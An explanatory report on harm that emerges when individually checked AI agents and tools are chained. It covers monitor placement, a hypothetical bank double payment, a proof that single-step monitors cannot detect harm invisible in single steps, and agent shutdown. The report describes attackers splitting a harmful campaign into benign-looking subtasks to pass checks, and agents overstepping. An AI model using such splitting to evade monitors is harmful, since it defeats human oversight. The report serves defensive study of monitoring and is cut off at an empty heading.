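# Harm that emerges across chains of individually monitored AI agents and tools

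## How agents and tools are chained, and where the checks sit

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act over many steps. A tool is any program or service that the agent can call, such as a database, a payment system or a scheduler. Developers link agents and tools into chains, in which one agent plans, others carry out parts of the plan, and tools act on their requests. Most safety checks on a chain cover only a single request, message, tool call or agent. Each of these can pass its check while the chain as a whole does damage, for instance by restarting a job that somebody had stopped. Harm that results from the combination of steps, and not from any one step, is called compositional harm.

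*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent's loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. The harness, the software around the model, turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. Many checks sit in the harness because actions pass through it before they take effect.

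For larger jobs, developers add an orchestrator, an agent or ordinary program that splits the work into subtasks and hands them to other agents, called subagents. In the Research system built by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a lead agent coordinates specialised subagents that work in parallel. Such arrangements are still less common than the attention they get suggests. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start their own worker agents. Agents working for different employees could also interact by accident through a shared calendar, document or codebase, so a chain can exist without anyone having planned it.

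### How work passes from one agent to another

The most direct way to chain agents is delegation, in which an orchestrator writes an instruction and a subagent starts work on it, usually knowing nothing else. Nous Research, which publishes the Hermes agent, warns developers that a subagent begins with a fresh conversation and doesn't know what its parent discussed or which tools its parent called. It gets only a goal and whatever context the parent writes down. Engineers often want this isolation. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that a subagent is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context, the text that the model has to attend to. But the subagent learns of a restriction the user set an hour earlier only if the parent passes it on.

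Work can also wait in a queue until an agent takes it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which a lead agent writes tasks on a shared list and its teammates work through them. Teammates do not inherit the lead's conversation, and when one finishes a task, it picks up the next free one by itself. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and the documentation gives no state for a task that someone has deliberately halted. Teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed, so the list can be out of date.

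Agents can influence each other through shared files even when they exchange no messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name, and each agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list.

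Finally, work can start on a timer. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes how Claude Code can re-run a prompt at set intervals. Anthropic also offers saved jobs, called routines, that run in the cloud without pausing for approval. By the time a prompt runs, the person who wrote it may be asleep or may have changed their mind.

### What each check receives

A local check allows or blocks something based on a single step, message, tool call or agent. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences that come with today's agents are mostly local rules that check one call or prompt at a time.

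An input filter checks a request before the agent acts on it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in the company's kit for building agents, input filters run only for the first agent in a chain and output filters only for the agent that produces the final answer, so agents in the middle get neither. Tool checks run only on the tools to which a developer has attached them. OpenAI advises developers who need to cover every tool call to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

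When a team of Claude Code agents runs in auto mode, a model called a classifier reviews every message between agents before delivery and classes it as acceptable or unacceptable. If one agent tells another that the user has approved something, the classifier treats the claim as untrusted. But it still relies mainly on the message itself, so it can't distinguish a plainly worded instruction to do a routine job from the same instruction sent after another agent has already done half of that job.

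The simplest permission checks compare a tool call with a list of allowed tools or test whether the credentials are valid. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more elaborate check. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder are allowed automatically. Everything else, including shell commands and starting subagents, goes to a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a call, and removes the results of earlier tool calls because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. Anthropic accepts that, without this information, the classifier cannot tell whether a job that the agent names but the user never mentioned came from a database or was made up.

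In a subagent's context, the orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's message normally would, so any task the orchestrator delegates looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs an extra check at delegation, while the task is still recognisable as the orchestrator's own choice.

Sometimes a person decides whether to permit an agent's action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next action approved 66 of 120 requests that broke the user's rules. Those who also saw the exact arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 39 of 120, and took a median of 39 seconds per decision instead of 16. With 20 people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the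 result suggests that much of what a reviewer needs is not in the request itself.

Classifiers now do much of this checking in place of people, and on single commands they do it better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The test is good evidence for the classifier when the danger is visible in a single command, but it did not cover harm spread across several commands that each look harmless.

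The broadest of the usual checks is a review of one agent's whole run. *trajectory-judge* (2026) includes a rule checker that reads the steps of a customer refund in order. It flags a refund if no passed eligibility check comes before it, or if the amount differs from the authorised maximum. A check on the refund call alone could miss the first error, because detecting it depends on earlier steps. However, the review covers only that agent's log, so it leaves out any work a second agent did earlier.

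### Alarms, gates and error rates

A check can be a gate, which holds an action back until it passes, or an alarm, which reports a problem while the agent carries on. *Cadence* (2026) describes an alarm that inspects a coding agent's run at fixed intervals without making the agent wait. This saves time, but a serious mistake can become irreparable before the inspection is finished, so a gate is the natural choice for payments and deletions.

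Real systems mix checks that can block an action with checks that only flag it. Anthropic's classifier can refuse a task on its way to a subagent, but when it reviews the subagent's actions at the end, it only attaches a warning to the results. An approval step may also be automatic by design. In Anthropic's agent teams, a teammate's request to have its plan approved is approved on arrival without review by the lead, although the edits and commands that follow still face permission checks.

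The true positive rate of either kind of check is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% for its full classifier on ordinary internal traffic, and a true positive rate of 83% on a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Suppose a system makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful. At those rates, the classifier would stop about 8 of the harmful calls and about 40 harmless ones. Its quick first stage, used alone, would stop 9 of the harmful calls, but its false positive rate of 8.5% means it would also stop about 850 harmless ones.

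Checks are more likely to wrongly stop a harmless chain as it gets longer. If errors are independent and the check on each call has a 0.4% chance of wrongly blocking it, a harmless chain of 50 calls has about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful stop. At 8.5% per call, a wrongful stop is nearly certain. Anyone who runs long chains therefore has a strong reason to tune each check to let through whatever looks ordinary by itself.

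### A double payment at a bank

In a hypothetical case, agent A at a bank runs job J, which resends 400 payments that failed the day before. After 240 have gone out, an operator halts J and agent A stops at once, but J stays open in the bank's job queue. Agent B, which clears unfinished work, finds J there and creates a new job, K, from J's original list. A payment tool runs K under valid credentials and sends all 400 payments. The 160 customers who were still waiting receive their money, but the other 240 are paid twice.

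The bank had all the usual checks in place, and each of them passed.

| Local check | What it received | Why it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter on agent B | The standing instruction to clear unfinished work | Bank staff wrote the instruction, and it asks for nothing forbidden |
| Classifier on messages | The text of job K, a request to resend 400 failed payments | The wording matches that of many legitimate jobs |
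| Permission check on the payment call | Credentials, payees and amounts | The credentials are valid, the payees are customers and the amounts are within limits |
| Review of agent A's run | 240 payments, a halt, then no further payments | Agent A obeyed the halt |
| Review of agent B's run | An open job in the queue and a new job to replace it | Clearing open jobs is agent B's role |

It is hard to fault any single row. Stricter settings on the permission check would not have helped, because each payment in K is correct on its own, and 160 of them were due. A filter that refuses to send the same payment number twice would also have passed K if the new job gave its payments new numbers. A human approver who saw only a request to run K would have had no more information than the classifier.

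Neither agent set out to resist the operator. Agent A complied with the order to halt, but the order left the task open for anyone to pick up, and agent B never received word of it. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: excess initiative, an honest mistake, instructions planted by an attacker, and a model that pursues a goal of its own. Agent B's action best fits an honest mistake. Training both agents to be more obedient would have changed nothing, since neither disobeyed an order.

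Yet anyone at the bank who compared the two agents' logs before K ran would have foreseen the double payment. Agent B's log showed that K was a copy of J, and Agent A's log showed that an operator had halted J after 240 payments had gone out. But each review covered only one agent, and no check required comparing the logs.

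## When harm belongs to the combination and not to any step

The double payment at the bank is a compositional harm, and the notion has an exact form. Let a chain consist of steps x₁ to xₙ. The combining function C gives the result of all the steps taken in order, and the harm test h returns 1 for a harmful result and 0 for a harmless one. The harm is compositional if

h(xᵢ) = 0 for every i, while h(C(x₁, …, xₙ)) = 1,

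where h(xᵢ) is the verdict on step i as if nothing else had happened. At the bank, x₁ is agent A's run of 240 payments and x₂ is job K, which agent B created. C adds up what each customer received, and h returns 1 if anyone received more than the bank owed. If A's run had been the only event, no customer would have received too much. The same is true of K, which by itself would have paid each of the 400 customers once. Together they paid 240 people twice.

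Both halves of the formula must use the same standard of harm. Someone who tested each payment for valid credentials but the total for correct amounts would find compositional harm everywhere, because the steps faced an easier test than the result. The term h stands for actual harm, which a check only estimates from the information it receives, and the estimate can be wrong.

### How the verdict depends on the step and the context

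Whether a harm is compositional depends on what counts as a step. If everything a bank's agents do in a day counts as one step, the harm sits inside that step and isn't compositional. If each character counts as a step, even a single command that deletes a customer database is a compositional harm, because no single character harms anyone. The definition is therefore useful only once the steps are fixed. A sensible choice is the unit that the system's own checks examine, such as a message, a tool call or one agent's run. The same chain can then be compositionally harmful under one set of checks and not under another.

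The answer also depends on how much of the history the test receives. Suppose we add the steps one at a time and apply h to the combined result after each. The result is harmless after the first step and harmful after the last, so the verdict must change from 0 to 1 at some step k. If each payment counts as a step, k is the first payment in K to a customer whom agent A had already paid. A test that receives the whole history will therefore classify some step as harmful in every case of compositional harm, though that step need not be the one at fault.

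The double payment would still count as compositional harm if the check on agent B could have read J's status, because the bank's queue listed J as "open" and reading that would have changed nothing. Suppose instead that the queue had shown J as halted after 240 payments. If the check had received that line, it would have had enough information to identify K as harmful, and passing K would have been a plain mistake. If the check had permission to look J up but its rule never did so, the harm would still have been compositional for that check, though easy to prevent. The details of the record also matter, because the word "halted" alone would have shown that K restarted stopped work, but not that 240 customers already had their money. A check that looks up agent A's job to judge agent B's is already a small piece of system-level monitoring rather than a local check.

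### What it is easily confused with

In many simpler oversight failures, a step is harmful by itself and a weak check passes it anyway. The dangerous commands that got past Anthropic's classifier in the vendor's test are examples. A better check on each command would have stopped them, but a better check on each payment would not have stopped the bank's payments. A long chain can contain both this kind of failure and compositional harm, in which each step is harmless alone.

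Anderson (2026) notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring during the evaluations that led its agents to attack the company Hugging Face. The agents' combined actions may well have done compositional harm, but because no checks were running, we cannot tell from this incident whether working checks on single steps would have missed it.

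*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists cascading failures, in which one agent's error passes through connected agents and grows, separately from harmful behaviour that arises from interaction and that no agent was designed to produce. The invented contact list in the AI Village was a cascade, since the first step was already false and correcting it would have ended the search. Cascades overlap with compositional harm when each error is small enough to tolerate. If ten agents in a row each round a cost estimate up by 5%, and errors of 5% are accepted, every agent has acted acceptably but the final figure is about 63% too high.

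The overlap is largest with plans that somebody splits up on purpose. Anderson describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude to break a cyber-espionage campaign into subtasks that looked benign, which other Claude agents then carried out. The formula has no term for intent, so a split plan counts if each piece is harmless by itself, but not if a piece only looks harmless. Breaking into a stranger's network does harm however the request is worded, so a check that passes it has missed a harmful step. Such a campaign probably contains both harmless pieces and pieces that only look harmless. For the defender, the main difference from an accident is that an attacker can change the pieces after seeing which ones pass, while agent B would have made the same mistake under any set of checks.

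### Accidents in which no component fails

The idea is older than AI agents. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) distinguishes accidents that start with a broken component from "component interaction accidents", in which every component does what its specification requires. A component has failed, in this sense, only if it does not perform its intended function, so brakes that a driver applies too late to avoid a collision have not failed. Making each part more reliable therefore does not necessarily make the whole safer. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the system and that engineers have to control it at that level.

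NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown, and the onboard software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown to keep the lander from tipping over. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors gave a brief false signal, as sensors of this type normally do, and the software recorded it as a touchdown. The software began to act on the sensor data at an altitude of 40 metres, so it shut down the engines there, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines this and four other accidents and finds that in most of them the components worked as specified but their combined behaviour was disastrous.

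The lander sent no data during its descent, so this account is probable but not proven. JPL managed the mission for NASA, and its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) found little doubt about the account. The report also complicates the example, because a review of the whole system did take place before the landing and missed the danger. A team of more than 50 senior experts had listed a premature touchdown signal among the things that could go wrong, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them.

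It is also debatable whether every component met its specification. The requirements for the whole spacecraft ruled out any use of the touchdown sensors until just before landing, but the requirements given to the software engineers omitted this restriction. The software met the engineers' requirements but arguably not the spacecraft's. *Specification errors*, a set of University of Washington course slides, leaves open whether the mistake was in the specification between modules, the code or the testing.

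Leveson's own account of how people explain accidents suggests that such disputes are hard to settle because an investigator can always trace events one step further back, and the choice of where to stop is partly arbitrary. After friendly fire brought down a US Army helicopter over Iraq in 1994, the official report traced events back only to the helicopter pilots' failure to change radio frequency, which made them look partly to blame. An independent account traced events further back, to the actions of the operation's commander.

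An ordinary lapse can also be part of a harmful combination. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, which killed 193 people, the crew member who should have closed the bow doors was asleep when the ship sailed. A sister ship had made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely. This time the ship was moving fast in shallow water, and its open car deck had no dividers to hold back water. Leveson points out that the people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable did not know how their choices affected one another. The open doors were a harmful step that a check could have caught, but they do not by themselves explain why the ship capsized.

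### The idea applied to AI agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about groups of AI agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They warn that errors that are acceptable in isolation may compound, and that a group may have dangerous capabilities or goals that no member has. They sort the failures by the agents' goals and their designers' intentions. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The bank's case is a failure to coordinate, since both agents were trying to get the failed payments out.

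Hammond and colleagues use the word "emergent" more narrowly. For them, a behaviour is emergent if a system of interacting parts exhibits it but no part does so individually, and they exclude what they call mere accumulations. In one of their examples, separate AI systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might together design dangerous new compounds, which none of them could do alone. In another, a group of moderation bots gradually shifts the political views of a site's users, although each bot only filters content or tries to keep people engaged.

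Hammond and colleagues' example of an accumulation comes from an experiment in which an adversary divided a harmful coding task between two models. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and a weaker model without safeguards together succeeded 43% of the time. This matters to anyone who tests models one at a time, but it required no collective goal or agency. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that in early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Anderson argues that later incidents have confirmed their warnings. The GTG-1002 campaign supports this for divided tasks, but people chose its target, so it is weak evidence that groups of agents form their own goals.

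*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) sets a stricter condition, under which a behaviour is emergent only if nobody can deduce or explain it from the behaviour of the single components. The double payment fails that condition because anyone with both agents' logs could have predicted it. Compositional harm is a broader category that includes both surprising results and results that follow from simple addition.

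### Joined data and shared budgets

Suppose one agent at a hospital is allowed to read and export visit records with a diagnosis, a date of birth and a postcode but no name. Another is allowed to read and export a mailing list with names, dates of birth and postcodes. Anyone who matches the two exports on date of birth and postcode can link many of the diagnoses to names. Hammond and colleagues mention such attacks as a reason to doubt that agents with restricted access are safe.

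Whether the harm is compositional depends on who joins the two exports. If both leave the hospital and an outsider joins them, no step inside the system puts a name beside a diagnosis, so the definition fits. If a third agent inside the hospital joins them, its output is harmful by itself, and a check on that output can stop it. A check on only the agent's request would probably let it through, because the request is to join two permitted files.

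Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of £10,000, and each has a personal limit of £6,000. Each spends £5,500, so together they overspend by £1,000. The combining function here is simple addition, and Hammond and colleagues would presumably call the harm an accumulation. It is still compositional, because either purchase alone would have stayed within the budget. A check with the full history would make the second buyer look responsible, but only because it happened to buy second.

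### Whether a better local rule would do

Stricter local rules can often prevent a harmful combination, but they also forbid many harmless ones, which raises the false positive rate. In the shared budget example, personal limits of £5,000 would stop the agents from overspending together, and nobody would need to compare their purchases. A sceptic might therefore blame the overspending on a badly written rule rather than call it emergent. But those limits would also block a harmless purchase in a month when one agent needs £5,500 and the other needs £1,000.

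An obvious and sensible rule for the bank is that no customer may receive the same money twice, but a check on one payment cannot apply this rule without a record of what other agents have already paid. A sceptic who wants to add that record is asking for system-level monitoring.

The sceptic is right, though, that calling a harm emergent doesn't excuse anyone. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and depend closely on one another. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, which itself adds complexity. Designers can also remove hazards, loosen the links between parts or add interlocks that block a dangerous combination. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers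 divided the airspace into sectors and limited the interactions between them. Designers don't have to foresee every route to an accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why a ship might sink. The bank's payment tool could mark each original debt as settled and refuse to pay it again. That would have stopped the 240 duplicates and let the other 160 payments through, even if nobody had imagined that agent B would copy a halted job.

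## What a check on single steps cannot detect

Whether a better classifier would have helped the bank depends on what single steps reveal. If the steps of a harmful chain look the same as the steps of ordinary chains, no check that sees one step at a time can tell them apart, however capable its model. This limit can be stated exactly in probability theory. Researchers in computer security and control engineering reached related conclusions decades before anyone chained AI agents together.

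### The limit and its proof

Let o stand for everything a check receives about one step, such as the text of a job. Let P(o) be the probability that a step from a harmless chain looks like o, and let Q(o) be the same probability for a step from a harmful chain. The total variation distance between P and Q is

TV = ½ Σ |Q(o) − P(o)|,

where the sum runs over every o that can occur. The distance is 0 if every o is equally common in both kinds of chain. It is 1 if nothing that occurs in one kind ever occurs in the other.

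Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove that for any check on a single step, the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR) is at most TV. Suppose the check flags o with probability f(o), which lies between 0 and 1. Its true positive rate is Σ f(o)Q(o) and its false positive rate is Σ f(o)P(o), so

TPR − FPR = Σ f(o) [Q(o) − P(o)].

This sum is largest when the check always flags o if Q(o) is greater than P(o) and never flags it otherwise, which leaves only the positive differences. Since P and Q each add up to 1, the positive and negative differences have the same total size, which is half of Σ |Q(o) − P(o)|. The largest possible value of the sum is therefore TV. The proof does not depend on how the check works, so it covers both a list of banned words and the best language model.

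Suppose the jobs in a bank's queue have one of three wordings, with these frequencies:

| Wording of the job | Harmless chains | Harmful chains |
|---|---|---|
| New payments | 70% | 60% |
| Resend | 25% | 30% |
| Urgent resend | 5% | 10% |

The total variation distance (TV) is half of 10 + 5 + 5 percentage points, or 0.10. The best check flags both kinds of resend, which catches 40% of the jobs from harmful chains but also flags 30% of the jobs from harmless ones. A stricter check that flags only urgent resends reduces false positives to 5% but catches only 10% of the jobs from harmful chains. If the two kinds of chain were equally common, even the best check would be wrong 45% of the time. This follows from the formula for the lowest possible error rate, ½ − ½TV, which *Decentralized Detection with Robust Information Privacy Protection* (2018) uses in one of its proofs.

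The bound also lets us infer a minimum distance from a classifier's measured error rates. Anthropic's classifier had a true positive rate of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, so the distance between overstepping and ordinary actions, based on the information the classifier received, must have been at least about 0.83, subject to the uncertainty of a small sample. Single actions therefore provided strong evidence of overstepping, which would be missing in chains where every action looks ordinary.

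### An example with two bits

Suppose a bank has two batches of payments, numbered 0 and 1. X is the batch an operator has just halted, and Y is the batch the next job runs. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In harmless traffic, the next job runs the other batch, so Y differs from X. In harmful traffic, it restarts the halted batch, so Y equals X.

| X and Y | Probability in harmless traffic | Probability in harmful traffic |
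|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 0 and 1 | ½ | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | ½ |

A check on the new job reads only Y, which is 0 half the time and 1 half the time in both harmful and harmless traffic. The distance between the two distributions of Y is therefore 0, so the check's true positive rate always equals its false positive rate. If it flags every job that runs batch 1, it catches half of the harmful restarts and stops half of the harmless jobs, which is no better than tossing a coin. The same is true of a check on X alone.

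The distance for the pair is ½(½ + ½ + ½ + ½) = 1, so a perfect check exists. It flags the job if Y equals X, which takes one line of code and no AI. A larger model or more training data would not improve the check on Y, because Y alone contains no information about the harm.

The number of batches doesn't matter. With 1,000 batches, and halts and new jobs spread evenly over them, Y alone still gives no information, and the comparison still gives the right answer every time.

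A monitor's accuracy doesn't always improve gradually as it receives more steps. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, each a 0 or 1 set by an independent fair coin toss, and the chain is harmful exactly if the total is even. Any 19 steps then look the same in harmful and harmless chains, so a monitor that receives 19 steps does no better than one that receives a single step. Few real harms are so extreme, but a monitor that receives most of the log won't necessarily catch most of the harm.

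### The cost of adding up alarms

In the two-bit example, stopping a chain whenever any local check raises an alarm is worse than doing nothing. Suppose one check tests X, another tests Y, and each raises an alarm if its bit is 1. Every harmless chain contains exactly one 1, so the rule stops it, while half of the harmful chains contain only zeros and pass.

The usual problem in longer chains is that false alarms add up. If each check has a 1% false positive rate and errors are independent, 18.2% of harmless 20-step chains (1 − 0.99²⁰) set off at least one alarm. A company that runs 50,000 of these chains a day and stops a chain at any alarm would wrongly stop about 9,100 of them.

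If single steps contain no evidence of harm and the checks' errors are independent in harmful chains too, the rule catches 18.2% of harmful chains, the same share as of harmless ones. With ten harmful chains a day, it would stop about two, and staff would have to find them among some 9,100 false alarms. To catch nine in ten harmful chains, the company would have to let the false positive rate of each check rise to about 10.9%, which would also stop nine in ten harmless chains.

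Hu and Wang give a general bound for this rule. If a chain has K steps and each check has a false positive rate of α, the rule catches at most a share Kα + ΣTVᵢ of harmful chains, where TVᵢ is the distance at step i. If the steps contain no evidence, the second term is zero, so the company can raise the detection rate only by accepting more false alarms.

Weak evidence still accumulates across steps. If the distance at each of the 20 steps is 0.02, a check with a 1% false positive rate can flag at most 3% of the steps in harmful chains. If the errors are independent, the rule catches at most 46% of harmful chains and also stops 18.2% of harmless ones.

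Counting alarms across a chain can work much better than stopping at the first one. Suppose a chain consists of 100 independent jobs with the wordings in the first table. A harmless chain contains 30 resends on average, and a harmful one contains 40. A monitor that flags any chain with more than 35 resends would catch about 82% of harmful chains and wrongly flag about 12% of harmless ones. A check on a single job can do no better than catching 40% of jobs from harmful chains while wrongly flagging 30% of jobs from harmless ones. But counting across several agents' steps is already a simple form of system-level monitoring, and it works only if each step provides some evidence of whether the chain is harmful.

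### Why a wider view may not be enough

The bound applies to any view, however wide, because o can be a whole log or a single message. In Hu and Wang's experiments, detection fell to chance when single steps contained no evidence, and a wider view helped only if it exposed the harmful form.

A monitor that received both jobs in full could have missed the bank's double payment in the same way. If K used new payment numbers and the monitor compared only those numbers, it would find no match. Comparing K with the original debts behind agent A's payments would reveal 240 debts that A had already paid.

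### Rules about several runs

In computer science, a trace is the sequence of states a system passes through in one run. Many rules can be tested on each trace separately. One example is a ban on writing to the network after reading a file. A check on the network write alone can't apply this ban, because whether the write is allowed depends on what the system read earlier, but a complete log of the run is enough.

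*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) covers rules that cannot be checked even with a complete log of one run. A hyperproperty is a property of a set of runs. One example is a limit on the average response time over all runs, since a slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough. Another is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. A run is then allowed only if the system could also have produced a run without the high-clearance commands in which low-clearance users observe the same events.

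The rule that the bank must not pay a debt twice is easier to check than noninterference. If a trace covers everything that happens at the bank, the rule concerns one trace, and a full log shows whether the bank paid twice. The rule concerns two traces only if the bank keeps a separate log for each agent. Noninterference is hard to check even with perfect logs. Suppose an agent with access to staff salaries writes a public report. To find out whether the salaries influenced the report, an auditor needs to know what the agent would have written without them, but logs only record what it actually did.

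Restricting a system can also make it violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that they must not depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original could do, but it breaks the rule. A filter that only removes behaviour can therefore still cause a violation.

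### Secure parts that form an insecure whole

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, considered whether systems that are secure on their own remain secure when connected. A later report that McCullough co-wrote for the US Air Force, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), contains a counterexample that closely resembles the two bits.

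System A receives and sends any number of secret messages, then publicly announces whether the total was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the messages that users sent in, because A also sends secret messages of its own at unpredictable times, and one more of these would change the answer. System B works the same way. Suppose someone connects the two so that each receives the other's secret messages and both stop counting at the same signal. Every message between them adds one to both totals. If A announces "odd" and B announces "even", anyone who compares the announcements learns that at least one secret message came from outside, which neither announcement reveals alone.

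Some requirements on single components do carry over to the systems built from them. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes a stricter property called restrictiveness, which a group of connected systems has if every member has it. Roughly, a system must respond to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input came just before. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that ordinary noninterference also carries over if there is no feedback, meaning that nothing a system sends out affects what it later receives. They also gave a way to preserve it when there is feedback.

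The £5,000 personal limits in the shared budget example work on the same principle. To rely on such a guarantee, someone has to establish that each component has the required property. This is realistic for a payment tool with a few hundred lines of code, but much harder for a language model, whose responses nobody can list in advance. Chains of agents also tend to have feedback, since subagents report back to the orchestrator that instructed them.

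### Who can see the problem and who can stop it

Control engineers studied a similar question for factories and communication networks: when can several local controllers enforce a rule on a whole system? *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) gives a necessary and sufficient condition. *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) explains its two parts. The system must be controllable, which means that an event nobody can block never breaks the rule. The rule must also be co-observable, which essentially means that whenever the next event would break the rule, at least one controller that can block that event can tell from its own observations that it should.

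The bank failed the second part. The review of agent A's run included a record of the halt but had no control over job K. The permission check could have blocked job K's payments, but it received no information that distinguished them from legitimate ones.

A weaker condition, joint observability, requires only that somebody who receives all the local records can tell good runs from bad ones. Tripakis and Rudie's *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* gives an example that meets this condition even though no observer can tell them apart alone. In good runs, events a and b alternate, as in "ababab". Bad runs end with extra b's, as in "ababb". One observer sees only the a's and the other only the b's. If a is a debt falling due and b is a payment, one log of the bad run shows two debts and the other shows three payments. Each log could have come from a good run, but anyone who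 has both can see that there is one payment too many.

Pooling the records can still fail if it loses the order of events. Tripakis (2004), in *Distributed Observation Problems*, points out that if one observer records "a" and another records "b", their combined records can't distinguish "ab" from "ba". If one log shows that an operator halted a job and another shows that the job ran, the bank needs to know which came first. Tripakis also proves that no algorithm can determine for every system whether the pooled records would be enough, so designers can't rely on a general-purpose tool to find such gaps.

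### How much real steps give away

Unlike the steps in the two-bit example, real steps usually leak some evidence. A copied job might arrive at an odd hour, or come from an agent that rarely creates jobs. Any such difference makes the distance in the bound greater than 0, so detection becomes possible. OpenAI, for example, found that a review of each action would have flagged most of its agents' dangerous actions. Developers have to measure how much evidence leaks in a given system, because they cannot derive it from the mathematics.

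What a check on single steps can detect probably differs between attacks and accidents. Attackers try to make each step look ordinary, but that effort can leave traces. An accident may leave fewer traces, even though nobody is hiding anything. Agent B created job K the same way and for the same reason as its legitimate jobs, so there was little reason for K to look different.

If a check catches many more steps from harmful chains than from harmless ones, single steps must contain evidence of the harm, but if it does not, either the evidence is missing or the check is poor. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, report a case of poor checks. They had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, including arcade games and managing the capacity of an online service, and asked the agents to add checks that run at every step. They then changed the environment so that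 many of the programs failed. The checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed between 52% and 89% of the failures in four of the five kinds of task, and caught all eight failures in the fifth.

Most of the missed failures were easy to detect from the programs' own records. In three domains, a simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their normal number missed only 7% to 9%. Cao and colleagues eliminated most of the misses by adding checks on 32 randomly chosen statistics of the recorded data. When Codex was told that it would be called back to repair the program only if a check failed, its misses fell from 69% to 6% in one game and from 95% to 0% in a report-compiling task. Three open models given the same information still missed at least 84%.

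Cao and colleagues studied failing programs, not harm spread across several agents, so their results do not test the bound, but they are a good reason not to attribute every miss to it. A developer whose check performs badly could give single steps from known harmful and harmless chains to the strongest reviewer available, human or model. If that reviewer can tell them apart, the check needs improvement. If the reviewer does no better than chance, the steps may still contain evidence in a form that nobody has recognised, but the developer would probably do better to start comparing steps. Models that judge a whole run have more to compare, though the bound also applies to what they see.

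## Stopping an agent and stopping its task

An agent has stopped when its process ends, so that the harness no longer runs the model or carries out its tool calls. A task has stopped when nothing running, queued, scheduled or stored will continue it. Either can happen without the other. At the bank, agent A stopped while job J stayed open in the queue. If somebody had withdrawn J, agent B could have kept clearing other jobs.

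After pressing stop, an operator mostly learns about the agent rather than its task. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what each kind of confirmation proves. An acknowledged cancellation shows that a service accepted the request or tried to carry it out. A process exit shows that one process ended, and a revoked credential shows that its issuer no longer accepts it. An operator can have all three confirmations while another service still holds a message that it accepted earlier and will act on. MCP and A2A, two standards for connecting agents with tools and with each other, treat cancellation as a request rather than a guarantee, because a remote service may already be past the point where it can stop.

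### How work outlives the agent that started it

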